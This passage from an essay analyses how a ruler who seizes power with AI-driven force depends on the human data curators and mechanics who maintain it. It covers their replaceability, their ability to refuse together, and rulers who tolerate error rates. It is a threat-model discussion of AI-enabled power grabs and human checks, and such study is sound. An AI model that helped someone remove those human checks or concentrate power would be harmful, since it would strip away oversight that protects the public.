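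The easier those people are to replace, the less they can restrain him. If labelling takes only good eyesight and a day's training, 150 curators may have less power than the only five mechanics who can repair the drones' engines. Their power also depends on whether they can refuse together. Mechanics in one depot can talk to each other, whereas curators who work alone on separate batches may not know that the others exist.

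A ruler who replaces the last people with AI becomes dependent on the AI instead. In the online discussion of Forethought's report, one commenter points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. Curators are among the few people who could check whether the weapons still do what the ruler wants. He has to rely on their honesty unless he dismisses them, which would leave him relying on software that only other software has tested.

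Rulers also differ in how reliable they need automated force to be. An army that mistakes decoys for tanks wastes missiles and loses ground, so its commanders have a strong reason to pay for accurate tests. A ruler who mainly wants to frighten people may not care that one checkpoint stop in five is a mistake, and may not bother to count. At a ten-point tolerance, fewer than two curators can maintain one task with yearly sets, and a ruler who doesn't measure errors needs no curators at all. His force would stay cheap to run because its errors would harm the drivers at the checkpoints rather than him.
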